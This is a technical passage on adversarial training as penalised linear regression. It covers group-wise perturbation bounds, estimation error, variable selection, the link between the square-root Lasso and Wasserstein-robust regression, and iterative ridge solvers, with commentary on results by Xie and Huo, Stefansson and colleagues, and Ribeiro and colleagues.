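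## Group perturbations, estimation error and variable selection, from 2024

The fast-rate theorem treats each coefficient separately, but inputs often form groups. Genes act in pathways, and a categorical input such as region is coded as several 0–1 columns that are meaningful only together. In the same paper as the theorem, Xie and Huo adapt adversarial training to such data by giving the attacker a separate budget for each group.

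### Perturbations bounded group by group

The p inputs form L non-overlapping groups, and Δˡ and βˡ are the parts of Δ and β in group l. The attacker may choose any Δ with ωₗ‖Δˡ‖₂ ≤ δ for every l, where the user sets the weights ωₗ. The attacker can therefore perturb all groups at once, each by a Euclidean length of up to δ/ωₗ.

Within one group, the attacker does most damage by moving parallel to βˡ, which changes the prediction by (δ/ωₗ)‖βˡ‖₂. The groups have separate budgets, so these amounts add up, and the training criterion becomes

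(1/n) Σ (|yᵢ − xᵢ'β| + δ Σₗ ‖βˡ‖₂/ωₗ)².

Group perturbation is the same as ℓ∞-perturbation when each group has one input and unit weight, and the same as ℓ2-perturbation when there is a single group. For groupings between these two cases, the dual norm has a kink wherever an entire group of coefficients is zero, but not where one coefficient in an otherwise nonzero group is zero. Training therefore drops whole groups and keeps nearly every coefficient in the groups that remain. The group Lasso uses the same norm as its penalty.

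Let J be the set of groups that contain nonzero true coefficients, g the number of these groups and |G_J| the number of coefficients in them. The group version of the restricted eigenvalue condition asks for a κ > 0 such that

‖Xv‖/√n ≥ κ‖v_J‖₂ whenever Σ_{l∉J} ‖vˡ‖₂/ωₗ ≤ 3 Σ_{l∈J} ‖vˡ‖₂/ωₗ,

for every choice of g groups, where v_J is the part of v in those groups. If also δ/ωₗ ≥ 2‖(X'ε)ˡ‖₂/‖ε‖₁ for every group, then

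‖X(β̂ − β*)‖²/n ≤ 6 Σ_{l∈J} (δ/ωₗ)² · max{ 9(‖ε‖₁/n)²/κ², 164‖β*‖₂² }.

The proof follows that of the fast-rate theorem with the new norm in place of ‖·‖₁, and it inherits the awkward term in ‖β*‖₂².

The rate depends on how large δ/ωₗ has to be. Xie and Huo assume that the columns within each group are orthogonal and have root-mean-square value one. The vector (X'ε)ˡ/√n then consists of pₗ independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, where pₗ is the size of the group. Its squared length is about σ²pₗ, and taking the largest over L groups adds a term of order σ² log L. So (δ/ωₗ)² must be of order (pₗ + log L)/n, and summing over the groups in J gives the rate

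(|G_J| + g log L)/n.

Under ℓ∞-perturbation, the bound grows by log p for each nonzero coefficient, but under group perturbation it grows by log L for each relevant group, plus 1 for each coefficient in that group.

### When grouping helps

In an example with p = 500, n = 400 and 125 groups of four, where the eight nonzero coefficients fill two groups, the rate s log p / n is 0.124 and the group rate is 0.044. In the published bounds, which are for half the prediction error, the constants are 192 for ℓ∞-perturbation and 432 for groups. Including these constants gives about 24 and 19, which removes most of the group rate's advantage.

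The larger constant comes mostly from rounding. Before the last step, the group proof has 144|G_J| + 432g log L, which reduces 19 to 13. A fairer comparison uses the smallest radii that the two theorems allow. The largest of 500 standard normal variables is typically about 3.1 in absolute value, and the longest of 125 four-dimensional standard normal vectors is about 3.7. Summing the squares gives 77 for eight coefficients and 27 for two groups, nearly the same ratio as between the two rates.

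The benefit depends on knowing the right groups. If the eight nonzero coefficients are in eight different groups, then |G_J| = 32 and g = 8, and the group rate rises to 0.177, which is worse than the rate for ℓ∞-perturbation.

Xie and Huo simulate the 500-coefficient model described earlier, dividing the coefficients into 125 consecutive groups of four. Only the first four and last four coefficients are nonzero, so they fill exactly two groups, which is a best case for grouping. The prediction error of group training also falls roughly like 1/n and is lower than that of plain training at every sample size. The paper reports no simulations in which the groups don't line up with the nonzero coefficients.

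Some of the difference may come from a weaker penalty rather than from the grouping. Xie and Huo choose both δ and δ/ωₗ to be of order 1/√n. If the two are equal, the group attacker can move a block of four inputs a distance of at most δ, while an attacker who can shift each input by δ can move the block 2δ. The four large coefficients, which are all close to one, then shrink by about half as much under the group attack.

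### From prediction error to estimation error

All the bounds so far concern the fitted values. Xie and Huo leave the estimation error, the distance between β̂ and β*, to future work, and the 2026 theorems of Stefansson and colleagues also bound only the prediction error. But the existing proofs already contain most of what is needed to bound the estimation error.

Recall that the fast-rate proof splits into two cases, depending on the sign of G = ‖v‖₁ + 2‖β*‖₁ − 2‖β̂‖₁, where v = β̂ − β*. If G ≥ 0, then v lies in the cone, and the restricted eigenvalue condition says that ‖v‖₂ is at most 1/γ times the square root of the prediction error. With m = ‖ε‖₁/n, this gives

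‖β̂ − β*‖₂ ≤ (√6 · δ√s/γ) · max{ 3m/γ, 12.8‖β*‖₂ },

which is of order √(s log p / n), as for the Lasso.

If G < 0, the same step cannot be used. The proof still shows that Xv is small, but v may lie outside the cone, where Xv can be close to zero even when v is large. The only remaining bound is ‖β̂‖₁ ≤ 9‖β*‖₁, so ‖v‖₁ could be as large as 10‖β*‖₁ however many observations there are.

The basic inequality in the proof does restrict how far v can leave the cone. With u² for the prediction error, it reads

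u² ≤ δmG + 2δ‖β̂‖₁u + δ²(‖β*‖₁² − ‖β̂‖₁²).

The middle term is at most u² + δ²‖β̂‖₁². After this substitution, both u and ‖β̂‖₁² cancel, which leaves G ≥ −δ‖β*‖₁²/m. Since G is at most 3‖v_S‖₁ − ‖v_Sᶜ‖₁, it follows in both cases that

‖v_Sᶜ‖₁ ≤ 3‖v_S‖₁ + δ‖β*‖₁²/m.

The last term bounds how much v can violate the cone condition, and it goes to zero with δ. If it is smaller than ‖v_S‖₁, then v lies in a slightly wider cone, with 4 in place of 3, and a restricted eigenvalue condition on that cone is enough. Otherwise, ‖v‖₁ is at most five times this term. So β̂ converges to β*, but for fixed σ and ‖β*‖₂ the second case allows an error of order s√(log p / n), which is too large by a factor of √s.

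The modified proof in the previous section removes this defect as well, because it keeps the error in the original cone. Dividing the square root of its prediction bound by γ gives

‖β̂ − β*‖₂ ≤ (3δ√s/γ²) · (‖ε‖₁/n + 1.5δ‖β*‖₁).

The ℓ1 error is at most 4√s times the right-hand side. With δ = 8√(log p / n) as before, the ℓ2 bound is about 19σ√(s log p / n)/γ² in large samples. The corresponding Lasso bound with A = 4 has the constant 16 instead of 19.

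For p = 10,000, ten coefficients equal to one and σ = γ = 1, the ℓ2 bound is 1.4 at n = 100,000 and 0.27 at n = 1,000,000. The true vector has ℓ2 norm 3.2, so even the sharper argument is informative only for large samples. The ℓ1 bound does supply a step that was missing earlier, and it implies that the adversarial risk of β̂ at a fixed attack radius approaches that of β* when s² log p / n goes to zero and the input variances stay bounded.

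*A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) gives an estimation bound for a related problem. Sparse principal component analysis looks for the direction in which the inputs vary most, among directions with few nonzero entries. One step of the paper's algorithm holds a vector α fixed and solves a set of adversarial regressions. The error bound for this step contains a term that does not vanish as n grows, which comes from the difference between α and the true direction. Sparse regression has no such term because only the coefficients have to be estimated.

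### The limiting distribution when p is fixed

An estimator β̂ can have a small estimation error and still have zeros in the wrong places. Xie and Huo (2024), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, study whether the zeros are in the right places when the number of coefficients is fixed and the sample grows. They consider generalised linear models, in which some function of the mean response is linear in the inputs. These include logistic regression, where the response is one of two labels.

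For small δ, the worst-case loss in such a model is approximately

average loss + δ‖β‖₁ · average |L'|,

where L' is the derivative of the loss with respect to x'β. In linear regression, |L'| is the absolute residual. In logistic regression, it is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. Either way, training adds an ℓ1 penalty whose weight depends on how badly the model fits.

Let δ = η/nᵃ for constants η and a. Sampling noise moves the estimates by an amount of order 1/√n, while the penalty moves them by an amount of order δ. Three regimes follow:

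- **δ shrinks faster than 1/√n (a > 1/2).** The penalty becomes negligible. The estimate has the same normal limit as ordinary regression, and coefficients whose true value is zero almost never come out as exactly zero.
- **δ shrinks like 1/√n (a = 1/2).** Noise and penalty have the same order, and both appear in the limit.
- **δ shrinks more slowly (a < 1/2).** The penalty dominates. The error is of order n⁻ᵃ, larger than 1/√n, and after multiplication by nᵃ it converges to a fixed vector.

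To prove this for a = 1/2, Xie and Huo write β = β* + u/√n and look at the training criterion as a function of u, multiplied by n. For linear regression with half the squared error as the loss, this function converges to

V(u) = ½u'Σu − z'u + cησ( Σ_{β*ⱼ≠0} sign(β*ⱼ)uⱼ + Σ_{β*ⱼ=0} |uⱼ| ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs (taken to have mean zero), z is normal with covariance σ²Σ, and c ≈ 0.80 as before. Because the functions are convex, their minimisers converge too, so √n(β̂ − β*) has the distribution of the minimiser of V. In other generalised linear models, V can contain a further linear term, because the average of |L'| itself changes with β. Symmetric noise removes that term in linear regression.

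When the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance one, the problem separates by coordinate. If β*ⱼ is zero, |uⱼ| has a kink at zero, so the estimate is exactly zero whenever the noise zⱼ satisfies |zⱼ| ≤ cησ. If β*ⱼ is not zero, there is no kink, and the penalty shifts the estimate towards zero by cησ/√n. The noise level cancels from the probability of an exact zero, which is another form of the pivotal property.

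The table gives the limiting values for a model with seven zero coefficients, calculated from V.

| η | One zero coefficient estimated as exactly zero | All seven estimated as zero | Bias of a nonzero coefficient, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 2% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 89% | 44% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 98% | 89% | 2.4 |

Setting the correct coefficients to zero therefore requires accepting a bias larger than the sampling error. This tradeoff worsens as the number of coefficients grows, because the penalty must exceed the largest of more noise terms. For p coefficients, η must be at least about √(2 log p)/0.80, which recovers the √(log p / n) scaling of the high-dimensional theory.

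### Whether 1/√n is the only radius that recovers zeros

Xie and Huo conclude that only a = 1/2 recovers zeros. They are right that a > 1/2 does not. For a < 1/2, they argue that the limit cannot put positive probability on zero because it is a nonrandom vector, but a nonrandom vector can have entries equal to zero.

When the inputs are uncorrelated, the limiting problem for an irrelevant coefficient is to minimise ½u² + cησ|u|, and the solution is u = 0. The estimates are also exactly zero with probability approaching one, because the penalty eventually exceeds the noise by any given factor. So in this case adversarial training selects the right variables in large samples, which contradicts the paper's proposition that the chance of selecting the right set stays below one for every a.

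With correlated inputs, whether adversarial training selects the right variables depends on a condition also used for the Lasso. The condition concerns the coefficients from regressing an irrelevant input on the relevant ones, each multiplied by the sign of the corresponding β*ⱼ. If their sum is below one in absolute value for every irrelevant input, training with a slowly shrinking radius correctly identifies which coefficients are zero. For example, two uncorrelated inputs might have positive effects, while an irrelevant input has correlation 0.4 with each, and all three have variance one. The sum is then 0.8, and training drops the irrelevant input. If the correlations are 0.6 instead, the sum is 1.2, and training keeps the irrelevant input however large the sample.

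Among the rates in this family, only a = 1/2 can produce exact zeros while keeping the error of order 1/√n, a narrower distinction than Xie and Huo suggest.

### Adaptive adversarial training

To set the correct coefficients to zero without the bias, Xie and Huo propose a second round of training. They first fit the model without any attack to get coefficients β̃, then run adversarial training in which input j may move by up to δ/|β̃ⱼ|. The attacker can move inputs with small first-stage coefficients much further, so the penalty on those coefficients is larger. Zou's 2006 adaptive Lasso reweights the ℓ1 penalty in the same way.

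With n = 10,000, σ = 1, uncorrelated inputs with variance one, and δ = n^(−2/3) ≈ 0.0022, the standard error of a coefficient is 0.01. If β*ⱼ = 1, input j can move by only about 0.0022, and the resulting bias is 0.0017, well below the standard error. If β*ⱼ = 0, its first-stage estimate is typically about 0.01, so the input can move by about 0.22. The penalty then outweighs any noise term smaller than 0.17, or 17 standard errors, and the coefficient becomes zero.

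Xie and Huo prove that when 1/2 < a < 1, the method finds the correct set of nonzero coefficients with probability approaching one, and its estimates of those coefficients have a normal limit centred on their true values. This holds whether or not the irrelevant inputs are correlated with the relevant ones. For uncorrelated inputs with variance one, the variances of all the estimates sum to about σ²s/n, compared with σ²p/n for least squares.

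The adaptive version is a peculiar defence because it trains against large changes to inputs that the model will not use and only tiny changes to those it will. Against an attacker who can change every input by up to the same amount, it offers no more protection in large samples than any other accurate estimate of β*.

The linear experiment uses ten standard normal inputs. The first three have coefficients 1, 0.8 and −0.4, and the other seven have coefficients of zero. The table gives the ℓ2 estimation errors.

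| Method | n = 100 | n = 400 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, δ = n^(−1/3) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Plain, δ = 1/√n | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Plain, δ = 1/n | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.030 |
| Adaptive, δ = n^(−2/3) | 0.16 | 0.059 | 0.025 |

The adaptive method has the smallest error from n = 400 onwards, but at n = 100, training with almost no attack is clearly better. The errors are also larger than they should be. With the stated noise variance of 0.01, least squares would have an error of about 0.03 at n = 100 and 0.01 at n = 1,000, a third of the errors for δ = 1/n. Inputs with a variance near 0.1 instead of 1 would explain both this gap and the errors at δ = 1/√n.

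In the logistic experiment, the adaptive method again needs a large sample to beat plain training. At n = 1,000, its error is 0.18, compared with 0.12 for plain training with δ = n^(−1/3). At n = 10,000, its error is 0.014, while the lowest error from plain training is 0.032.

On California house prices, a dataset with eight inputs, the adaptive method has a test error of 0.64 at n = 100, while the other methods have at most 0.38. At n = 1,500 it has the lowest error, but only slightly, at 0.321 compared with 0.323 for plain training with δ = 1/n. Selecting variables can't help much when there are so few inputs.

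### What is missing when p exceeds n

None of these selection results apply when there are more coefficients than observations. They assume that the loss has a unique minimiser and that the first stage estimates every coefficient with an error of order 1/√n. Least squares can't achieve that accuracy in this setting, so it can't be used to compute the weights.

The first-stage weights must converge to β* fast enough, although Xie and Huo remark that any convergent weights would do. For a zero coefficient, δ/|β̃ⱼ| has to be large compared with 1/√n. With δ = n^(−2/3), this requires |β̃ⱼ| to shrink faster than n^(−1/6), and a slower first stage would leave irrelevant inputs in the model. The Lasso, or plain adversarial training with the estimation bound above, is fast enough if s and log p grow slowly. Because these methods return exact zeros, Xie and Huo suggest replacing a zero weight with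 1/n. This lets the attacker move that input so far that the second stage will almost certainly drop it, even if it is relevant. A high-dimensional theorem would therefore have to show that the first stage rarely misses relevant inputs.

For plain adversarial training, Xie and Huo point to the primal-dual witness method, a standard way of proving that the Lasso finds the right variables. One first solves the problem using only the relevant inputs, and then checks that adding any other input would not lower the criterion. Let r̂ be the residuals of the restricted fit β̂, and ŝ their signs. For adversarial training, the check for an irrelevant input j is

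|xⱼ'(r̂ + δ‖β̂‖₁ŝ)|/n < δ(‖r̂‖₁/n + δ‖β̂‖₁),

where xⱼ is the jth column of X. The Lasso check has only r̂ on the left and a constant on the right. Here the right side depends on the fit, and the left side contains the residual signs, which depend on the noise and on the fitted coefficients together. If the signs behaved like independent coin flips, the extra term would be at most of order δ‖β*‖₁√(log p / n). This is small compared with δσ as long as ‖β*‖₁ is well below σ√(n / log p), the same limit as in the modified fast-rate proof. Turning this heuristic into a proof requires control over the signs of the fitted residuals, not just those of the noise.

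Xie (2026), in *Adversarially Perturbed Precision Matrix Estimation*, gives a witness proof for a related problem, estimating the precision matrix. This is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and for normal data a zero entry means that two variables are independent given all the others. Finding the worst ℓ∞-perturbation is NP-hard here, so Xie minimises a convex upper bound instead. The method recovers the correct zeros in large samples if δ is of order √(log p / n) and the zero entries do not interact too strongly with the nonzero ones. The penalty weights in the bound depend only on δ and the average size of each variable, so one can calculate them before fitting. In regression the weights depend on the residuals of the fit, so the proof does not apply directly.

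The estimation bound also gives a cruder way to select variables. If every estimated coefficient is within τ of its true value, and every nonzero β*ⱼ exceeds 2τ in absolute value, then dropping the variables whose estimates are below τ in absolute value leaves exactly the right ones. In the example with ten coefficients equal to one, the bound is small enough at a million observations (0.27) but not at 100,000 (1.4). The user would also need to know τ, which depends on σ, γ and ‖β*‖₁, so this procedure is no longer pivotal.

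## Square-root Lasso and adversarial training as one family, 2025 to 2026

The square-root Lasso and adversarial training under ℓ∞-perturbation have similar penalties and error rates, and neither requires the user to know the noise level. In 2026, Stefansson and colleagues proved error bounds for a family of worst-case regressions with these two methods at its ends. Members of the family differ in how freely an adversary may divide a shared budget of changes among the observations.

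### The worst case over nearby distributions

In distributionally robust regression, the adversary changes the distribution of the data instead of individual inputs. The sample is a distribution with probability 1/n at each of its n observations. The adversary can move this probability to other points, and can split the probability at one observation among several points. Moving an amount m of probability over a distance d adds m·dᵏ to a total. The Wasserstein distance of order k between two distributions is the kth root of the smallest total needed to turn one into the other. For k = ∞, it is the longest distance that any probability has to move.

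The estimator β̂ solves

minimise over β: max over Q of E_Q(y − x'β)²,

where Q ranges over all distributions within distance δ of the sample. Stefansson and colleagues let only the inputs move, by giving any change to a response an infinite cost.

The error bounds below rely on the penalty that the adversary creates, as in the Lasso theory. Such methods are often justified by arguing that the true distribution probably lies within distance δ of the sample, but that argument fails here because every distribution Q that the adversary can reach has the same n response values as the sample. If the noise is continuous, the adversary therefore cannot reach the true distribution, however large δ is.

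### A separate radius for each observation

For orders k from 2 to ∞, the worst-case risk equals

max over t of (1/n) Σ (|yᵢ − xᵢ'β| + tᵢ‖β‖∗)²,

where the radii tᵢ are nonnegative and the average of tᵢᵏ is at most δᵏ. For k = ∞, this means that no tᵢ exceeds δ. Each observation has its own perturbation radius, and all of them draw on one budget. Stefansson and colleagues prove the identity with Lagrangian duality, but for finite k a direct argument also works:

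1. Sand that travels a distance t from observation i does most damage in the direction that raises the absolute residual from |rᵢ| to |rᵢ| + t‖β‖∗, as in adversarial training.
2. Write c = tᵏ for the cost per unit of sand. The squared error is then rᵢ² + 2|rᵢ|‖β‖∗c^(1/k) + ‖β‖∗²c^(2/k). For k ≥ 2, both exponents are at most one, so this is a concave function of c.
3. By concavity, splitting a heap and sending its parts different distances does no more damage than moving the whole heap at the same average cost. The adversary therefore needs only one distance tᵢ per observation.

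When the order k is below 2, the adversary can do unlimited damage by moving a small fraction of the probability mass very far. Moving a fraction m a distance δ/m^(1/k) uses the whole budget and adds at least δ²‖β‖∗²·m^(1 − 2/k) to the risk. Because 1 − 2/k is negative, this amount grows without limit as m shrinks. Every nonzero β therefore has infinite risk for any positive δ, and the zero vector is the only sensible estimate.

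At order 2, the constraint limits the root-mean-square radius to δ. By the triangle inequality, the worst root-mean-square error is at most

‖y − Xβ‖/√n + δ‖β‖∗,

and the adversary attains this by making each tᵢ proportional to |rᵢ|. With ℓ∞-perturbations, it is the square-root Lasso criterion with λ = δ. At order ∞, the adversary has no reason to hold back on any observation, so every tᵢ equals δ and the result is adversarial training.

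The next table uses the earlier example, with residuals 3 and 1, ‖β‖₁ = 1 and δ = 0.1, and adds two orders in between.

| Order | Radius at residual 3 | Radius at residual 1 | Worst mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.134 | 0.045 | 5.457 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.069 | 5.434 |
| 6 | 0.108 | 0.087 | 5.420 |
| ∞ | 0.100 | 0.100 | 5.410 |

At low orders, the adversary concentrates its perturbations on the observations the model already fits badly. For a given δ, the square-root Lasso is the most pessimistic member of the family and adversarial training is the least.

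### The slow rate for every order

The theorems measure the noise by

N = ((1/n) Σ|εᵢ|^q)^(1/q), where 1/k + 1/q = 1.

This is the root-mean-square noise at order 2 and the average absolute noise at order ∞. If

δ > 2‖X'ε‖/(nN),

with the attack norm in the numerator, then

‖X(β̂ − β*)‖²/n ≤ 6δN‖β*‖∗ + 2δ²‖β*‖∗².

As in the 2023 theorem, this bound requires neither sparsity nor a condition on the design, and the noise level cancels from the condition on δ. For ℓ∞-perturbations, Gaussian noise and inputs bounded by M, Stefansson and colleagues set δ = KM√(log(p/ξ)/n) with K > 2√π ≈ 3.54, and the same radius works for every order. For large n, the prediction error is then of order 1/√n with probability at least 1 − 4ξ.

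The proof compares the criterion at β̂ and β*, which bounds the prediction error by

2ε'X(β̂ − β*)/n + 2δN‖β*‖∗ + δ²‖β*‖∗².

The noise term depends on ‖β̂‖∗, which a separate lemma bounds by (3 + δ‖β*‖∗/N)‖β*‖∗. Substituting this bound gives the constants 6 and 2.

For orders strictly between 2 and ∞, the published proof of the lemma contains a sign error. It multiplies an upper bound on Σtᵢ|εᵢ| by ‖β*‖∗ − ‖β̂‖∗, which may be negative. The lemma is still true, because the proof works if the radii that are worst for β* are replaced with radii proportional to |εᵢ|^(q−1). At orders 2 and ∞ both choices give the same radii, so the error does not affect the square-root Lasso or adversarial training.

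### The fast rate and its extra factors

For ℓ∞-perturbations, an s-sparse β* and a design that satisfies the restricted eigenvalue condition with constant γ, Stefansson and colleagues prove that

‖X(β̂ − β*)‖²/n ≤ δ² · max{ 4C²‖β*‖₁², 16B²s²/γ² },

where C = 3 + δ‖β*‖₁/N and B = 3N + (2MC + δC + δ)‖β*‖₁. With δ of order 1/√n, this falls like 1/n. That statement treats p, s, M and ‖β*‖₁ as constants, and in high-dimensional regression they are often what matters.

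Xie and Huo's 2024 bound for adversarial training is 6δ²s times the larger of 9N²/γ² and 164‖β*‖₂². The 2026 bound covers every order but has s² in place of s. B also includes a term of about 6M‖β*‖₁ that does not shrink as n grows. If all s nonzero coefficients equal one, the 2024 bound grows like δ²s² and the 2026 bound like δ²s⁴.

The s² comes from a loose step in the proof, which bounds the ℓ1 norm of the error on the relevant coordinates by s times its ℓ2 norm. A factor of √s is enough for a vector with s entries, and using it turns s² into s. The product of s and ‖β*‖₁² is also avoidable. It comes from bounding the change in the fitted values, X(β̂ − β*), separately for each input, whereas Xie and Huo keep this change as a multiple of the square root of the prediction error.

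Their approach extends to all orders. As in the 2024 proof, let v = β̂ − β*, u = ‖Xv‖/√n and G = ‖v‖₁ + 2‖β*‖₁ − 2‖β̂‖₁. Choose the radii proportional to |εᵢ|^(q−1), as in the repair above, and write τ for their root-mean-square value, which is at most δ. Comparing the criterion at β̂ and β* gives

(u − τ‖β̂‖₁)² ≤ δNG + δ²‖β*‖₁².

If G is negative, then u ≤ δ(‖β̂‖₁ + ‖β*‖₁). Otherwise v lies in the cone, and the restricted eigenvalue condition gives G ≤ 3√s·u/γ. In both cases, the limit on ‖β̂‖₁ leads to

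‖X(β̂ − β*)‖²/n ≤ δ² · (36sN²/γ² + 4(C² + 1)‖β*‖₁²).

Since ‖β*‖₁² is at most s‖β*‖₂², this bound depends on s and β* in the same way as the 2024 bound, but it does not require a limit M on the entries of X. The next table compares the bounds for adversarial training with p = 10,000, ten coefficients equal to one, σ = γ = 1, inputs of ±1 and δ = 8√(log p / n).

| Fast-rate bound | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
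|---|---|---|
| Xie and Huo, 2024 | 580 | 58 |
| Stefansson and colleagues, 2026 | 69,000 | 4,600 |
| The same with s instead of s² | 6,900 | 460 |
| Revised bound for all orders | 41 | 2.9 |

For adversarial training alone, the modified version of Xie and Huo's proof described earlier gives still better values, 2.0 and 0.07. At order 2, the remaining term in ‖β*‖₁ is certainly an artefact, because Belloni and colleagues' bound for the square-root Lasso does not depend on the size of β*.

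### When the fit is exact and when it is zero

The thresholds that Ribeiro and colleagues found for adversarial training in 2023 also extend to the family. The zero vector is optimal exactly when

δ ≥ ‖X'y‖/(n^(1/k)‖y‖_q).

For adversarial training under ℓ∞-perturbation with centred normal responses and standardised inputs, this is the earlier threshold, about 1.25 times the largest absolute correlation between an input and the response. The factor falls to 1.19 at order 6, 1.11 at order 3 and 1 for the square-root Lasso.

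At the other extreme, the interpolation threshold for every order above 2 is the same as for adversarial training, 1/(n‖α̂‖∞), where α̂ solves the dual problem described earlier. At order 2 the threshold is 1/(√n‖α̂‖₂), where α̂ is the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm if there are several. If the dual problem has a unique solution, the order-2 threshold equals the other threshold multiplied by the ratio of α̂'s largest absolute entry to its root-mean-square entry.

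The threshold jumps at order 2 because the adversary can then put its whole budget on a single observation. When the fit misses one response by a small amount h, doing so raises the root of the criterion by about h/√n. At higher orders, concentrating the budget uses too much of it, so the radii stay nearly equal and the root rises by only about h/n. A small miss therefore raises the root more under the square-root Lasso, and the exact fit remains optimal up to a larger δ.

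Stefansson and colleagues checked the thresholds on simulated data with 30 observations and 60 coefficients. The training error fell to the level of rounding error at the predicted radii. These radii were the same for orders 3, 6 and ∞, and larger for order 2.

### Simulations of the two rates

The fast-rate experiment has ten coefficients, five equal to 3 and the rest zero. The inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and σ = 0.5. For orders 2, 3, 6 and ∞, the prediction error fell like 1/n. Unlike Xie and Huo's simulation, this one used radii that meet the theorem's condition. Even so, the bound is far above the actual errors. Always predicting zero gives an error of about 15, and by the printed formula, guaranteeing a smaller error would take tens of millions of observations.

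The slow-rate experiment used two coefficients, β* = (2, −1), and a correlation between the inputs that rose with the sample size n as 1 − 3/√n. The restricted eigenvalue constant then goes to zero, and the errors fell at the rate 1/√n for all four orders.

The penalty causes this slow rate. Moving from (2, −1) to (1, 0) cuts the ℓ1 norm from 3 to 1 and adds only 6/√n to the prediction error, because the two inputs are almost interchangeable. The penalty's weight shrinks at the same 1/√n rate, so the penalty still reduces the norm at the expense of accuracy as n grows. Ordinary least squares has an expected prediction error of 2σ²/n here at any correlation below one. The penalised estimators would also have the fast rate if the correlation stayed fixed as n grew.

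Neither rate experiment has more coefficients than observations, so neither tests the setting sparse methods are designed for. The experiments also give no reason to prefer an intermediate order. Stefansson and colleagues leave open whether the order substantially affects the error in any problem.

### Solving the problem by repeated ridge regression

Linear adversarial training is a convex problem, but in 2022 Ribeiro and colleagues called its optimisation "still quite inefficient" and pointed out that the Lasso had fast specialised algorithms. Two years later, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced a solver that replaces the problem with a sequence of weighted ridge regressions, each with a closed-form solution.

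The solver relies on an identity known as the η-trick. For positive numbers a₀, …, a_p,

(a₀ + … + a_p)² = min over η of Σ aⱼ²/ηⱼ,

where the weights ηⱼ are positive and sum to one. The minimum is at ηⱼ = aⱼ/(a₀ + … + a_p). For ℓ∞-perturbation, each observation contributes a squared sum to the training criterion, with a₀ = |rᵢ| and aⱼ = δ|βⱼ|. Once the weights are fixed, only squares of residuals and coefficients remain, and minimising over β is a ridge regression.

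Let β̃ be the current estimate, r̃ᵢ its residuals and Aᵢ = |r̃ᵢ| + δ‖β̃‖₁. The next estimate minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ'β)² + Σⱼ gⱼβⱼ², with wᵢ = Aᵢ/|r̃ᵢ| and gⱼ = δ(ΣᵢAᵢ)/|β̃ⱼ|.

The update printed in the 2024 paper omits δ from Aᵢ, but the 2026 version includes it. The solver computes new weights from the new estimate and repeats.

One iteration is easy to do by hand for a single observation, x = (2, 1) and y = 3, with δ = 0.1 and starting point β̃ = (1, 0.5).

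1. The prediction is 2.5, the residual is 0.5 and ‖β̃‖₁ = 1.5, so A = 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. The training criterion is 0.65² ≈ 0.42.
2. The weights are w = 0.65/0.5 = 1.3, g₁ = 0.065/1 = 0.065 and g₂ = 0.065/0.5 = 0.13. The smaller coefficient gets the larger penalty.
3. Minimising 1.3(3 − 2β₁ − β₂)² + 0.065β₁² + 0.13β₂² gives β = (1.319, 0.330). The residual falls to 0.033 and the criterion to 0.039.

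The ratio of the first coefficient to the second has risen from 2 to 4. In this example it doubles at every iteration, so the estimates converge to (1.5, 0), the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. The criterion there is 0.0225.

The second coefficient approaches zero without reaching it, so anyone who wants a list of selected variables must choose a threshold below which a coefficient counts as zero. The penalty on that coefficient grows without limit, as does the weight on the observation as its residual approaches zero. To keep the computation stable, Ribeiro and colleagues replace each |aⱼ| with √(aⱼ² + ϵ), where ϵ = 10⁻²⁰. They can also guarantee convergence when ϵ is positive. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* uses the same solver with a similar safeguard.

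### How fast the solvers are

When p exceeds n, each ridge regression requires solving only an n × n system. The general convex solver CVXPY first turns the problem into a quadratic programme whose size grows with n + p, so a small n does not help. If n and p are both large, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend solving each ridge regression only approximately, by the conjugate gradient method, because the weights will change in the next iteration anyway.

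They report these running times in seconds:

| Coefficients | CVXPY, default | CVXPY with MOSEK | Repeated ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 141.0 | 31.6 | 12.9 |
| 30,000 | 164.6 | 100.3 | 41.9 |

At 30,000 coefficients, the specialised solver is about four times as fast as the default and 2.4 times as fast as MOSEK, which needs a licence. The wheat example, where the default solver had not finished after a day, suggests a much larger advantage. Plain gradient descent on the training criterion converges far more slowly because the criterion has kinks. In one comparison, it was still about 10⁻⁶ above the minimum after 10,000 iterations, while the conjugate gradient version came within 10⁻¹⁰ after 100.

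Stefansson and colleagues adapt the solver to the whole family by recomputing the radii tᵢ before each update of the weights. At orders 2 and ∞, the radii have simple formulas, and the solver was several orders of magnitude faster than a general saddle-point method on the fast-rate experiment. At orders 3 and 6, the solver has to find the radii by numerical search, and it was only slightly faster.

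### The kernel version

*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) extends adversarial training to nonlinear functions. A kernel method maps each input x to a feature vector φ(x), possibly with infinitely many entries, and fits a function f that is linear in those features. Attacks on the input are hard to analyse because f is not linear in x, so the paper instead lets the attacker move φ(x) by a distance of up to δ. The training criterion becomes the average of (|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + δ‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is the length of f in the feature space. Repeated kernel ridge regression minimises this criterion.

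Protection against feature changes also covers small input changes. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−g‖x − x'‖₂²), an input change of Euclidean length up to √(log(2/(2 − δ²))/g) moves the features by at most δ. (The paper prints δ where this formula has δ², which overstates the protection at small radii. With g = 1 and δ = 0.1, the correct length is 0.07 and the printed formula gives 0.23.)

The slow rate and the pivotal property also hold in the kernel setting. If the true function has length R and the kernel satisfies k(x, x) = 1, setting δ proportional to 1/√n gives a prediction error of order σR/√n without knowledge of σ. For kernel ridge regression with a penalty chosen without knowing σ/R, the corresponding bound is of order (σ² + R²)/√n. When R = 1 and σ = 0.1, this bound is about ten times as large, ignoring constants.

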